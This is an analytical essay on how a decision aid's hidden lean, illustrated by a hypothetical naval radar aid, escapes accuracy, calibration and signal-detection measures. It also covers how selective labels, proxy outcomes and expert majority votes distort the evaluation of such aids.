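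Decision theorists call this the problem of flat maxima. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remark that researchers had already rediscovered it perhaps a dozen times. Winterfeldt and Edwards were worried about experiments that paid subjects for correct answers so that they would place their cutoffs in the best position. In a task with even odds and equal payoffs, they found that a subject whose cutoff was a full standard deviation from the best position would lose only about 10 per cent of the expected winnings, or less. A developer who adjusts an aid's cutoff to maximise accuracy has the same problem, because accuracy changes little over a wide range of settings.

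Random variation in the cutoff also lowers accuracy only slightly, for the same reason. Suppose a third aid's cutoff varies randomly from contact to contact around the authorised threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.64. It would get 58.4 of the 100 close calls right, as many as the skewed aid, while labelling 50 of them hostile. An evaluator with only the accuracy figures could not tell whether an aid's cutoff was consistently shifted in one direction or varied at random.

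Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded from this that the world holds together because even serious errors of judgment usually do little harm. That is fair if only the average payoff matters. Here the aid makes only 1.6 extra errors, and the commander has more reason to care about the 11.6 additional harmless craft it labels hostile. If both kinds of error count equally, catching ten more threats nearly makes up for those false alarms. But it was up to the commander to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, and the commander had chosen a different balance.

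### How many contacts would reveal the gap

A small difference in accuracy is still a difference, and with enough contacts an evaluator could detect it. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of declaring one where none exists. If each aid labels its own separate sample, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, the number of contacts required for each aid is roughly:

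n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The gap is 0.157 of a percentage point before rounding, and the answer is about 350,000 contacts per aid.

Giving both aids the same contacts is much more efficient. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired data, uses only the cases where one system is right and the other is wrong. The chance of detecting a gap then depends on the number of cases, the size of the gap and how often the two systems have the same outcome. If the two radar aids compute identical scores and differ only in their cutoffs, they disagree on 21.6 contacts in every 1,000, and the required number of contacts falls to about 70,000.

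That assumption is favourable because two aids from different developers would also disagree for reasons unrelated to their cutoffs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of language models, paired tests needed fewer cases than unpaired tests by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The factor for the radar aids is about 5, near the top of that range. At the median factor, a paired test of the aids would need about 165,000 contacts.

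A command post that handles 200 contacts a month would take 29 years to reach 70,000. Experiments are also likely to fall short. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, and even if each participant had judged 100 different contacts, the total for an average study would be under 31,000.

An evaluator who knew which contacts were close calls could set the clear ones aside. The gap would then be 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.16, and separate samples of about 15,400 close calls per aid would be enough. But close calls make up a tenth of the traffic, so collecting that many would still take 154,000 contacts for each aid. With paired samples, setting the clear contacts aside saves only the work of labelling them, because the two aids never differ on them. An evaluator who counted hostile labels could detect their rise from 50 to 71.6 in every 100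 close calls with a far smaller sample.

### How stated confidence can look calibrated

Many aids state a confidence for each label, which a user can treat as advice on how much to trust it. Suppose the skewed aid states 98 per cent for the clear contacts and 58 per cent for the close calls, which matches how often it is right on each. On a plot of stated confidence against accuracy, both points would lie on the diagonal, and an officer who trusted each label exactly as much as its stated confidence suggested would seem perfectly calibrated.

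In the close calls, the aid's accuracy differs between the two labels. It labels 71.6 of them hostile, and 40.0 of those labels, or 56 per cent, are correct. It labels 28.4 not hostile, and 18.4 of those, or 65 per cent, are correct. The overall figure of 58 per cent is therefore too high for the hostile label and too low for the not hostile label.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, distinguish two standards that an evaluator could apply here. Confidence calibration requires only that, among all answers given with confidence q, a share q are right:

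P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q

What they call top-label calibration requires this for each answer separately:

P(answer is right | confidence = q, answer = a) = q

Gupta and Ramdas argue for the stricter version from the patient's point of view. A patient who is told they have disease D with probability 0.6 wants to know how often people given that same diagnosis and confidence really had D. Confidence calibration tells them only how often diagnoses made with confidence 0.6 were right, whatever the disease. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, half of the patients are diagnosed with one disease and half with another, all with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20 per cent of the time and the second is always right. Together they are right 60 per cent of the time, so the confidence calibration is perfect, even though 0.6 is too high for the first diagnosis and too low for the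 second.

Something similar happens in practice. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on small photographs from ten categories. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was about the same. But within this range, the network was right about 20 per cent of the time when it chose one category and about 90 per cent when it chose another. These two percentages are probably rough, because nearly 92 per cent of the test images received a confidence above 0.9, leaving few in this range. Across four networks, though, the average calibration error was often two to three times as large when they measured it separately for each category the network chose.

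When measured separately for each label, the skewed radar aid's average error on close calls rises from almost zero to 3.6 percentage points. Averaged over all 1,000 contacts, it is under 0.4 percentage points, assuming the clear contacts show no error for either label. An evaluator could easily dismiss that as noise.

The terminology makes it hard to tell which standard a developer has met. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses "top-label confidence calibration" for the looser standard, which it describes as the weakest notion of calibration in the literature. It also defines class-wise calibration, which compares the stated probability of each possible answer with how often that answer is true. The skewed aid would fail this standard too. When it labels a close call "not hostile" with 58 per cent confidence, it implies a 42 per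 cent chance that the contact is hostile, but the actual figure is 35 per cent.

The aid's developer could meet the stricter standard by changing the stated confidence to 56 per cent for "hostile" and 65 per cent for "not hostile". The aid would then be calibrated for each label, and the officer would know to give "hostile" labels less weight. But the cutoff would not have moved, so the aid would still label 71.6 of every 100 close calls hostile.

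### How a careful user passes the skew on

An officer with well-calibrated trust relies on the aid more for close calls than for clear contacts, which they can identify themselves. On the close calls they may do little better than guess, so an aid that is right 58 per cent of the time is worth following. Lee and See would say this officer's trust has high specificity.

Suppose the officer decides the 900 clear contacts alone and follows the skewed aid on all 100 close calls. The final decisions then include the aid's full skew, which is 21.6 extra "hostile" calls per 1,000 contacts. If the officer instead followed the aid on 100 contacts picked at random, only about ten would be close calls, and there would be about two extra "hostile" calls (assuming the officer's own judgment doesn't lean). The officer therefore takes on about ten times as much of the skew by deferring on the close calls,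 where deferring makes the most sense.

The officer's scores would not reveal that the aid leans one way. If the officer's own first answers on close calls are guesses, their best strategy is to always follow the aid, because each of its two labels is right more often than not. In Guo's framework, with equal weights for the two errors, the officer would then match the rational benchmark exactly. Schemmer's relative self-reliance would be zero on the close calls, which looks bad, but it would also be zero for an officer who always followed the even-handed aid on those calls.

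Most officers would have some evidence of their own. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) describes how an ideal user would combine it with the aid's label. The user's criterion is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable their own evidence must be if the contact is hostile than if it is harmless before the user treats it as hostile. If the odds are even and both kinds of error are equally bad, an unaided officer should require a ratio of 1. The officer should multiply this ratio by F/H after a "hostile" label and by (1 − F)/(1 − H) after a "not hostile" label. For the skewed aid, these come to 0.79 and 1.85. Because this aid gives "hostile" labels so freely, a "hostile" label should lower the officer's standard of evidence a little, and a "not hostile" label should raise it a lot.

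An officer who knows only that the aid is right on 58 per cent of close calls can't make that distinction. They would treat the two labels as equally strong evidence and use ratios of 0.71 and 1.41. If the officer's own evidence on close calls is as good as the aid's and independent of it, the results per 100 close calls would be as follows.

| What the officer does | Final decisions of "hostile" | Final decisions correct |
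|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 71.6 | 58.4 |
| Weighs the aid by its overall accuracy on close calls | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Weighs each label by the aid's two error rates | 52.1 | 62.5 |

The officer in the middle row trusts the aid as much as its accuracy warrants and uses their own evidence sensibly, but still passes on about half of the skew. Learning the two error rates would remove most of the remaining skew, but it would make the officer right on only 0.4 more close calls out of 100. Neither the officer nor an evaluator would therefore see much reason, from accuracy alone, to find out those rates.

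It is less certain how closely people follow aids on close calls. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise tend to rely more on advice, often inappropriately, as tasks become more complex. This suggests that novices would adopt much of an aid's skew. The older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest less reliance. In one, participants listened for a faint sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. They changed their criterion in response to the cue, but by less than they should have. They gave more weight to a highly accurate cue, apparently at the expense of listening, even though detecting the sound alone was easier than relying on the cue. Most command posts would presumably want a highly accurate aid, and a skewed aid can be highly accurate on clear contacts.

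Meyer and Kuchar also calculate how too much or too little trust affects the joint performance of a user and an aid. As trust rises above the ideal level, the pair's performance approaches that of the aid alone, and as trust falls below it, that of the user alone. But they measure performance by the pair's combined sensitivity, which by design excludes the criterion, so a lean that passes from the aid to the pair would not appear in their results either.

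### When a skew does cost accuracy

The skew barely shows in the score with the numbers in this example, but it would show with others. A larger lean lowers accuracy more, but only up to a limit. An aid that labelled every close call hostile would still get 50 of the 100 right, and its overall accuracy would be 93.2 per cent, one point below the even-handed aid's. Detecting that gap would take about 9,300 contacts per aid, or 3,900 if both aids labelled the same ones. A navy could do this with recorded tracks, but an aid that leaned this far would no longer be judging close calls at all.

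The drop in accuracy also depends on the share of close calls. If they made up half of the traffic instead of a tenth, the original skew would lower accuracy from 79.0 to 78.2 per cent, and about 43,000 contacts per aid would be enough to detect the drop.

A skew also reduces accuracy more when the aid is better at telling the two kinds of contact apart. With a d′ of 2 on the doubtful contacts, moving the cutoff to −0.59 would reduce accuracy on them from 84.1 to 80.2 per cent, a loss of about 4 points instead of 1.6. The approximate formula for the loss, (d′/4) φ(d′/2) c², is largest when d′ is 2 and becomes small again at higher values, because few contacts then lie near the cutoff. Winterfeldt and Edwards likewise found that misplaced cutoffs cause the largest losses at intermediate sensitivities. But contacts that an aid can sort with 84 per cent accuracy are hardly close calls, so this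 exception mostly concerns skews that extend well beyond close calls.

Unequal base rates make the largest difference. Suppose only 20 of the 100 close calls are hostile. The even-handed aid still gets 60 right, while the skewed aid gets 45.5, so their overall accuracies are 94.2 and 92.7 per cent. An evaluator would have a good chance of noticing the gap. But if the aid leaned equally far in the other direction, to c = +0.59, it would get 71.4 of the close calls right and its overall accuracy would be 95.3 per cent, even though it would miss 12.6 of the 20 hostile contacts, against 8 for the even-handed aid. When one answer is much more common, accuracy depends on the direction of the lean and rises when the aid leans towards the common answer, whatever threshold the commander has authorised.

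## The reply from signal detection theory

A defender of per-decision scoring can accept all these calculations and blame accuracy as a measure, rather than marking decisions against a known answer. An evaluator who has the answer key needed to compute accuracy can also use it to report separate measures of skill (d′) and lean (c), without collecting new data.

The reply works very well for the two radar aids. On the close calls both have a d′ of 0.51, but c is zero for the even-handed aid and −0.59 for the skewed one. The difference also shows up in a small sample. With n hostile and n harmless contacts, the sampling variance of c is roughly:

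var(c) ≈ (1/4n) × [H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²]

For the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, an evaluator would need about 39 hostile and 39 harmless close calls per aid, compared with about 15,400 close calls per aid when using accuracy. An evaluator who couldn't pick out the close calls could still calculate c over all 1,000 contacts. For the skewed aid, it would be about −0.19 if half the clear contacts are hostile and the aid's few errors on them are split equally between misses and false alarms.

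### Where the cutoff should be

A value of c shows a skew only when someone compares it with the authorised threshold, and the theory includes a formula for choosing that threshold. Meyer and Kuchar express it as a likelihood ratio, β*. If P is the share of cases that are signals:

β* = [(1 − P)/P] × [(cost of false alarm − cost of correct rejection)/(cost of miss − cost of hit)]

The first factor is the odds against a signal, so the judge should require stronger evidence when signals are rare. The second factor compares how much a false alarm matters with how much a miss matters. When the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, ln β = c × d′, so the best value of c is ln β*/d′.

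The commander in the example counts both errors equally, and half the close calls are hostile, so β* is 1 and the best c is zero. If the commander considered a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, β* would be 0.5. For close calls, where d′ is 0.51, the best c would then be −1.37, and an aid set there would label about 91 of every 100 close calls hostile. For the clear contacts, where 98 per cent accuracy implies a d′ of about 4.1, the same weighting would move the best c only to −0.17.

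Close calls are therefore extremely sensitive to the weights. The skewed aid's c of −0.59 corresponds to a β of 0.74, which would be exactly right for a commander who thought a miss about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator must know the authorised weights fairly precisely to call the aid skewed, and a commander's statement that "misses are somewhat worse" is not precise enough.

People also may not find the best criterion on their own. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in factory inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection in which people adjusted their criteria too little for base rates and payoffs, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta".

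### Two criteria for one officer

An officer needs a separate criterion for each label, as the ratios of 0.79 and 1.85 for the skewed aid showed. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which signals and noise are equally common, a false alarm costs half as much as a miss, and the user and the aid each have a d′ of 1. The aid leans slightly towards alerting, with a c of −0.3. Working alone, the user should set c at −0.693. With the aid, the user should lower it to −1.321 after an alert and raise it to 0.313 when there is none.

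On the scale of ln β, the gap between the two criteria depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the user's skill or the costs of error. An officer whose d′ on close calls is also 0.51 should use criteria of −0.80 and +0.80 with the even-handed aid, but −0.47 and +1.21 with the skewed one. A navy that replaced one aid with the other would see almost no change in accuracy, yet its officers would need to change both criteria.

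Researchers can measure how far real users do this. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. (This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than Lee and See's.) Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate both from shifts in the user's criterion:

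compliance = c without the aid − c after an alert

reliance = c after no alert − c without the aid

In the experiment, 80 students picked out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. The students' own d′ was about 1.8. Half of them worked with a strong aid (d′ of 2.6) and half with a weak one (d′ of 1.05). Both aids had a neutral criterion. Half of each group learned after every decision whether it was right.

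| | Strong aid, feedback | Strong aid, no feedback | Weak aid, feedback | Weak aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| d′ of student and aid together | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Even with feedback, the students did slightly worse with the strong aid than the aid would have done alone. With the weak aid, they did worse than they had unaided. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate, giving its advice some weight whatever its quality and wanting to contribute something themselves. Students who trusted their aid more after training relied on it more when it gave no alert, but the link between trust and compliance with its alerts was too weak to detect. A single trust rating would not have shown this difference between the two responses.

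*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) also used shifts in criterion to measure reliance. The aid in the study queried a target's transponder. A reply identified a friend, but silence could come from an enemy or from a friend without a working transponder. Half of the 24 participants knew how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their criteria to changes in its reliability more appropriately than the others did.

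### False-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids

Meyer's distinction suggested that an aid prone to false alarms should make people comply less with its alerts, and an aid prone to misses should make them rely less on its silence, with neither kind of error affecting the other response. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 undergraduates, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. A quarter of the participants had no aid, a quarter had a perfect one, and the rest had aids that were right on 60 per cent of trials.

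One of the unreliable aids made only false alarms, 32 of them in 80 trials, and the other made only misses, also 32. Counting half an error where an aid made none, as Dixon and colleagues do for their participants, gives both aids a sensitivity (d′) of 1.40. Their accuracy is also the same, so they differ only in their criterion (c), which is −1.54 for the first aid and +1.54 for the second.

The miss-prone and false-alarm-prone aids had identical reliability scores, but the participants' own d′ was 2.61 with the first and 2.04 with the second, compared with 3.03 without an aid. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even on trials when no alarm sounded and nothing was wrong, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway.

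But Dixon and colleagues found no significant differences in the participants' own criteria. This may be because, with only eight people in each condition, they could have detected only large differences. Another plausible reason is that they had told participants which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the response was correct. With this information, participants acted on 93 per cent of the aid's correct alarms but only 35 per cent of its false ones.

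Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know that an aid leans one way in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). Seventy participants looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, and the aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. At both of its settings, the aid was right on 83 per cent of images and had a d′ of 2.00. Out of 50 images with a mine and 50 without, it produced 11 misses and 6 false alarms at one setting and 5 misses and 12 false alarms at the other. These counts give a c of about +0.20 at the first setting and −0.29 at the second.

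Every participant used both settings, but only half knew the false-alarm rates. Nobody received feedback after the training block. Among participants who didn't know the rates, the average criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, a little over a fifth of the aid's shift. Among those who did, it fell from 1.12 to 1.09, a difference that chance could explain.

The usual scores would not have revealed the change. Participants were right on 81 per cent of images at the first setting and 82 per cent at the second, and their trust in the aid did not differ detectably between the two. Knocton and colleagues conclude that trust may be less sensitive to an aid's lean than to its reliability. Participants who were told about the lean also trusted the aid more overall.

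Knocton and colleagues regard the uninformed group's shift as potentially undesirable because the chance of a mine had not changed. Signal detection theory supports them if the relative harm of misses and false alarms had not changed either. But navies usually set a low threshold on mine-detection aids deliberately because a missed mine can sink a ship, and the informed participants heard that their commander had chosen the setting. If a commander lowers the threshold to catch more mines, an operator who holds their own criterion steady may be undoing an authorised decision.

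### When a recommendation moves the user

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that c can reveal something accuracy misses. In the study, 290 people in Britain saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading clues, and judged whether a given theme was present in each set. The simulated aid used answers prepared with GPT-4 and was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

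A control group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criteria did.

| Help given | Difference in c from the control group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
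| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tool | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw recommendations therefore needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. In the groups that saw a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation, the criterion also fell between training and testing. An evaluator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the five designs were interchangeable.

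These figures describe the users' criterion and don't show that the aid was skewed. Benk and Miller don't report c for the aid's own recommendations, and an unbiased aid could have produced the same shift. The baseline for c in their model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes, and an aid that recommends yes half the time would tend to make them say it more often. If themes were present in half the puzzles and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is one depends on the criterion people should have used.

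They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not the criterion. This evidence is thin, because the participants were lay people and similar criteria overall do not show that recommendations moved the more knowledgeable participants as far as the less knowledgeable ones.

### Hit rates need an answer key

Calculating c in these experiments required ground truth for each item. The experimenters had it because they made the cases themselves. Knocton and colleagues inserted synthetic mines into their sonar images, and Dixon and colleagues programmed the gauge to fail.

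Experimenters can know the correct answer even for extremely close calls. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), 79 soldiers decided whether to shoot figures in a virtual town and received an electric shock or a vibration for each mistake. Friend and enemy wore different camouflage, and the researchers made the task harder by blending the two patterns. The hardest figures wore 51 per cent of one pattern and 49 per cent of the other. Cantelon and colleagues note that even these had an "objectively correct answer", since the software recorded the blend for each figure. A duty officer looking at a doubtful radar track has no such record to check.

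Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel on a task modelled closely on real searches for threats on the seabed. They also embedded artificial targets, ten in each set of sonar data. They say that operators on real missions often inspect an entire data set that contains no threats. The hit rate for such a mission would be zero divided by zero, so c would be undefined. Smith and colleagues also withhold the aid's own hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so readers cannot calculate its criterion even in the simulation.

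Without an answer key, an evaluator can still count how often the aid labels a contact hostile, but that count depends on both the aid's lean and the share of contacts that are hostile. The skewed radar aid labels 71.6 of every 100 doubtful contacts hostile when half of them are. A neutral aid with a d′ of 2 would label the same number hostile if about 82 of every 100 were.

### When the signal is an error in the advice

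A criterion also depends on what the researcher defines as the signal. For a radar aid, the signal is a hostile contact. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) is about people who supervise AI systems, and it defines the signal as an error in the system's output. Sensitivity then means how well the overseer detects errors, and response bias means how readily the overseer reports an error given some evidence of one.

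This is a sensible way to study oversight, but the resulting c measures the overseer's readiness to object, not which way the aid leans. Suppose an officer reviews the skewed aid's labels on 100 close calls, of which 31.6 are false alarms and 10.0 are misses. The officer objects to 40 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the right ones, whichever label the aid gave. Their c is +0.77, which means they are reluctant to object. If the same officer reviews an aid that leans equally far the other way, with 31.6 misses and 10.0 false alarms, and objects at the same rates, their c is again +0.77. Yet after the officer's corrections, the final decision is "hostile" on about 61 close calls with the first aid and 39 with the second.

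The two definitions are easy to confuse because both yield a number called c. Benk and Miller cite Langer and colleagues when they argue that good oversight needs a stable criterion. But in Benk and Miller's experiment, a hit means correctly finding a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI. A person's criterion could stay stable under one definition while shifting under the other.

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so their definition might cover an aid's lean. They add that the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. The authorised threshold could serve as one, and a label would then be wrong whenever the aid's cutoff and the commander's gave different answers. But to spot such a label, the overseer would have to know where the contact's score lay relative to both cutoffs. A single doubtful boat labelled "hostile" looks the same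 to the overseer whether the label came from the aid's lean or from ordinary noise.

### Opposite leans that cancel

Even with a perfect key and the right definition of the signal, c can miss a skew if it is calculated across cases on which the aid leans in different directions. Suppose the radar aid leans towards "hostile" for vessels from country A, with a c of −0.59, and equally far towards "not hostile" for vessels from country B. The commander has authorised a neutral threshold for both. Each country accounts for 100 close calls, half of them hostile, and d′ is 0.51 for each.

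| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.0% | 36.8% | 58.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 63.2% | 20.0% | 41.6% |
| Share labelled hostile | 71.6% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Share labelled correctly | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| c | −0.59 | +0.59 | 0.00 |

Harmless vessels from country A are more than three times as likely to be labelled hostile as harmless vessels from country B, and hostile vessels from B are more than three times as likely to be labelled harmless as hostile vessels from A. When the two countries are pooled, the criterion is exactly neutral, and the only sign of the problem is a d′ of 0.43 instead of 0.51, which an evaluator would probably attribute to a slightly worse radar. A better radar would improve the aid's sensitivity but would not remove either lean.

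The obvious answer, and a good one, is to compute c separately for each country. A gap of 1.18 between two criteria is very large, so a couple of dozen close calls from each country would be enough to detect it. This estimate uses the same approximation as before, which is rough for samples this small.

The evaluator would still have to decide whether the gap was a skew. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a c of −0.59 is the best setting when about 57 per cent of the close calls are hostile, and +0.59 is best when about 43 per cent are. If the hostile share differed by that much between the two countries' vessels, and the commander had authorised using that difference, the aid would be correctly set for both. On close calls, a modest mistake about a subgroup's base rate can therefore lead the evaluator to misjudge whether an aid is skewed.

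It is harder to think of dividing the contacts by country in the first place. Von Felten and colleagues knew to count dengue diagnoses because they had built the lean into the aid's training data. An evaluator who receives a finished aid doesn't have that information. Suppose the navy records ten yes-or-no facts about each contact, such as whether it is under way, is near a port or answered a radio call. Any combination of answers to one or more of these questions defines a subgroup, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, subgroups. Even if the aid had no skew anywhere, testing each subgroup at the usual 5 per cent level would flag nearly 3,000 on average.

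A stricter test would remove most of those false leads, but each comparison would need about four times as many cases. A command post that handles 200 contacts a month, a tenth of them close calls, collects 240 close calls in a year. Splitting these by all ten facts at once would create 1,024 subgroups, most of them empty. The evaluator therefore has to choose a few divisions in advance, based on a suspicion about how the aid might lean. If the lean depends on something that nobody recorded, such as the shipyard that built the vessel, no choice of divisions will isolate it.

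## Whether close calls have a right answer, and when a lean is an error

Dividing the contacts by country, or by anything else, helps only if the evaluator knows what each contact really was. For a close call, that answer may be missing or misleading because nobody ever observes the outcome, the officer's decision changes it, the records contain only a stand-in for what matters, or experts disagree without either side being mistaken.

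Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment*, use the term "outcome measurement error" for unobserved outcomes, altered outcomes and stand-ins. They point out that researchers usually treat the outcome the aid predicts as the truth and use it to count people as over- or under-reliant. If a person was trying to judge something else, the count can be wrong even if it is calculated correctly.

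### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are known only for cases decided one way, so those cases are not a random sample of all cases. Lenders have the same problem, because an applicant who never received a loan can't default on it.

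In the command post, the missing outcomes are those of the contacts that officers fired on. Suppose an officer follows the aid on all 100 close calls from the earlier example, fires on every contact it labels hostile, and leaves nothing identifiable of those contacts. Only the contacts that the officer lets pass are later identified.

| | Even-handed aid | Skewed aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fired on, identity unknown | 50.0 | 71.6 |
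| Let pass, harmless | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Let pass, hostile | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Errors as a share of known outcomes | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy if everything fired on counts as hostile | 80% | 90% |

Every recorded error is a miss, because a false alarm destroys the evidence that it was false. The aid that leans towards "hostile" therefore seems to use that label too rarely, and an evaluator who trusted the record might lower the aid's cutoff further. This aid also scores better on both measures in the table. An aid that labelled every close call hostile would have no recorded errors.

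The skewed aid's true accuracy on these contacts is 58.4 per cent. From the record alone, the evaluator can tell only that it lies between 18.4 per cent (if every contact fired on was harmless) and 90 per cent (if every one was hostile). Narrowing such a range to a single figure requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded evidence accounts for any link between a case's outcome and whether anyone observed it, and that every type of case is sometimes observed.

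The first assumption fails if the officer acted on something that nobody recorded, such as a pilot's tone of voice on the radio. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the second assumption rarely reasonable, because the labelled data never include cases that people find very easy to place in the unobserved class, such as a contact that every officer would fire on and whose identity is therefore never established.

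Close calls should be easier to check than clear ones, because officers disagree about them and some doubtful contacts of each type will get through and be identified. But this depends on officers deciding for themselves. Once they all defer to the same aid on close calls, as careful users have good reason to do, the aid's cutoff determines which contacts anyone ever identifies.

### Decisions that change the outcome

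Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate, but the decision helped produce it. Suppose officers warn 40 doubtful contacts, 30 of which meant to attack, and 20 of those 30 turn away because of the warning, so the record shows 10 attacks. An evaluator who counted only the contacts that attacked as hostile would conclude that 30 of the 40 warnings were needless, when only 10 were.

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu give the example of a social worker who prevents abuse by investigating a high-risk family. The data then contain a family with worrying characteristics and a good outcome. A model trained on many such families will underestimate the risk for those that benefited most from help. When the model predicts a low risk for a similar family and the social worker investigates anyway, the evaluation counts this as another case of under-reliance.

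Waiting for more information doesn't solve this, because the evaluator already knows what happened to the family but not what would have happened without the investigation. How the record distorts an aid's apparent skew also depends on how people act. If warnings deter attackers, the record will make an aid that readily labels contacts "hostile" look more skewed than it is, whereas the record of contacts fired on made such an aid look less skewed.

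### Records that stand in for something else

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu are mainly concerned with the gap between what people try to judge and what an institution happens to record. Their child-welfare example is the Allegheny County Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers in Pennsylvania assess whether a child is at risk. The tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years, because the county has records of that. The social workers mostly want to know whether the child is in danger now, and some have reported overriding the tool partly for this reason.

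Suppose the tool predicts foster placement perfectly. It is then always right by the score's standard, so a worker's agreement counts as appropriate reliance and an override counts as under-reliance.

| Serious abuse? | Placed in foster care? | Worker's decision | Score records | By the worker's own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Investigates, against the tool | Under-reliance | Justified override |
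| Yes | No | Doesn't investigate, as the tool advises | Appropriate reliance | Missed abuse |
| No | Yes | Investigates, as the tool advises | Appropriate reliance | False alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Doesn't investigate, against the tool | Under-reliance | Missed abuse |

Only the last row's verdict is correct. A county that acted on the score would train its staff to stop making the overrides in the top row. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu worry that organisations will put this kind of pressure on people who are right to disagree.

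In their bail example, by contrast, risk tools often rate young defendants as high-risk because youth predicts re-arrest. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they regard young people as less culpable. Suppose a tool flags 30 young defendants, a judge releases all of them, and the police later re-arrest 18. A measure that scores decisions against re-arrest would count those 18 releases as wrongly rejecting good advice.

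Re-arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, since the police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. But even with a perfect record of crime, the judge might accept the tool's estimate of the risk and still disagree with its threshold, believing that it takes a higher risk to justify jailing a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old. If the law authorises such leniency, a tool that applies one cutoff to everyone leans towards detaining young people, however accurate its predictions are.

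A stand-in can also hide a skew by building it into the answer key. Suppose the navy's key counts a contact as hostile if it belonged to an enemy force, but the commander cares whether its crew meant to attack. An aid that learned from the same records will label enemy rescue helicopters hostile, and each of those labels will match the key. The aid could then have an exactly neutral c when scored against the key and still lean heavily towards "hostile" by the commander's standard.

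### Experts who disagree without being wrong

When the records contain no usable outcome, evaluators often ask experts and treat the majority's answer as the truth. But experts disagree on close calls. Suppose that for each of 100 doubtful contacts, 60 per cent of qualified officers would say "hostile". The number of "hostile" labels then depends on how many officers the evaluator asks, even if no officer's opinion changes. If one officer labels each contact, about 60 of the 100 labels will be "hostile". If the majority of three officers decides each label, about 65 will be, and with eleven officers, about 75. Polling every officer would make all 100 labels "hostile".

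An aid that called all 100 contacts hostile would agree with the majority-vote key every time. An aid that said "hostile" as often as the officers do, on 60 contacts picked at random, would agree with it only 60 per cent of the time. Majority voting turns a mild lean among the experts into a complete one, so an aid scores best by leaning completely too.

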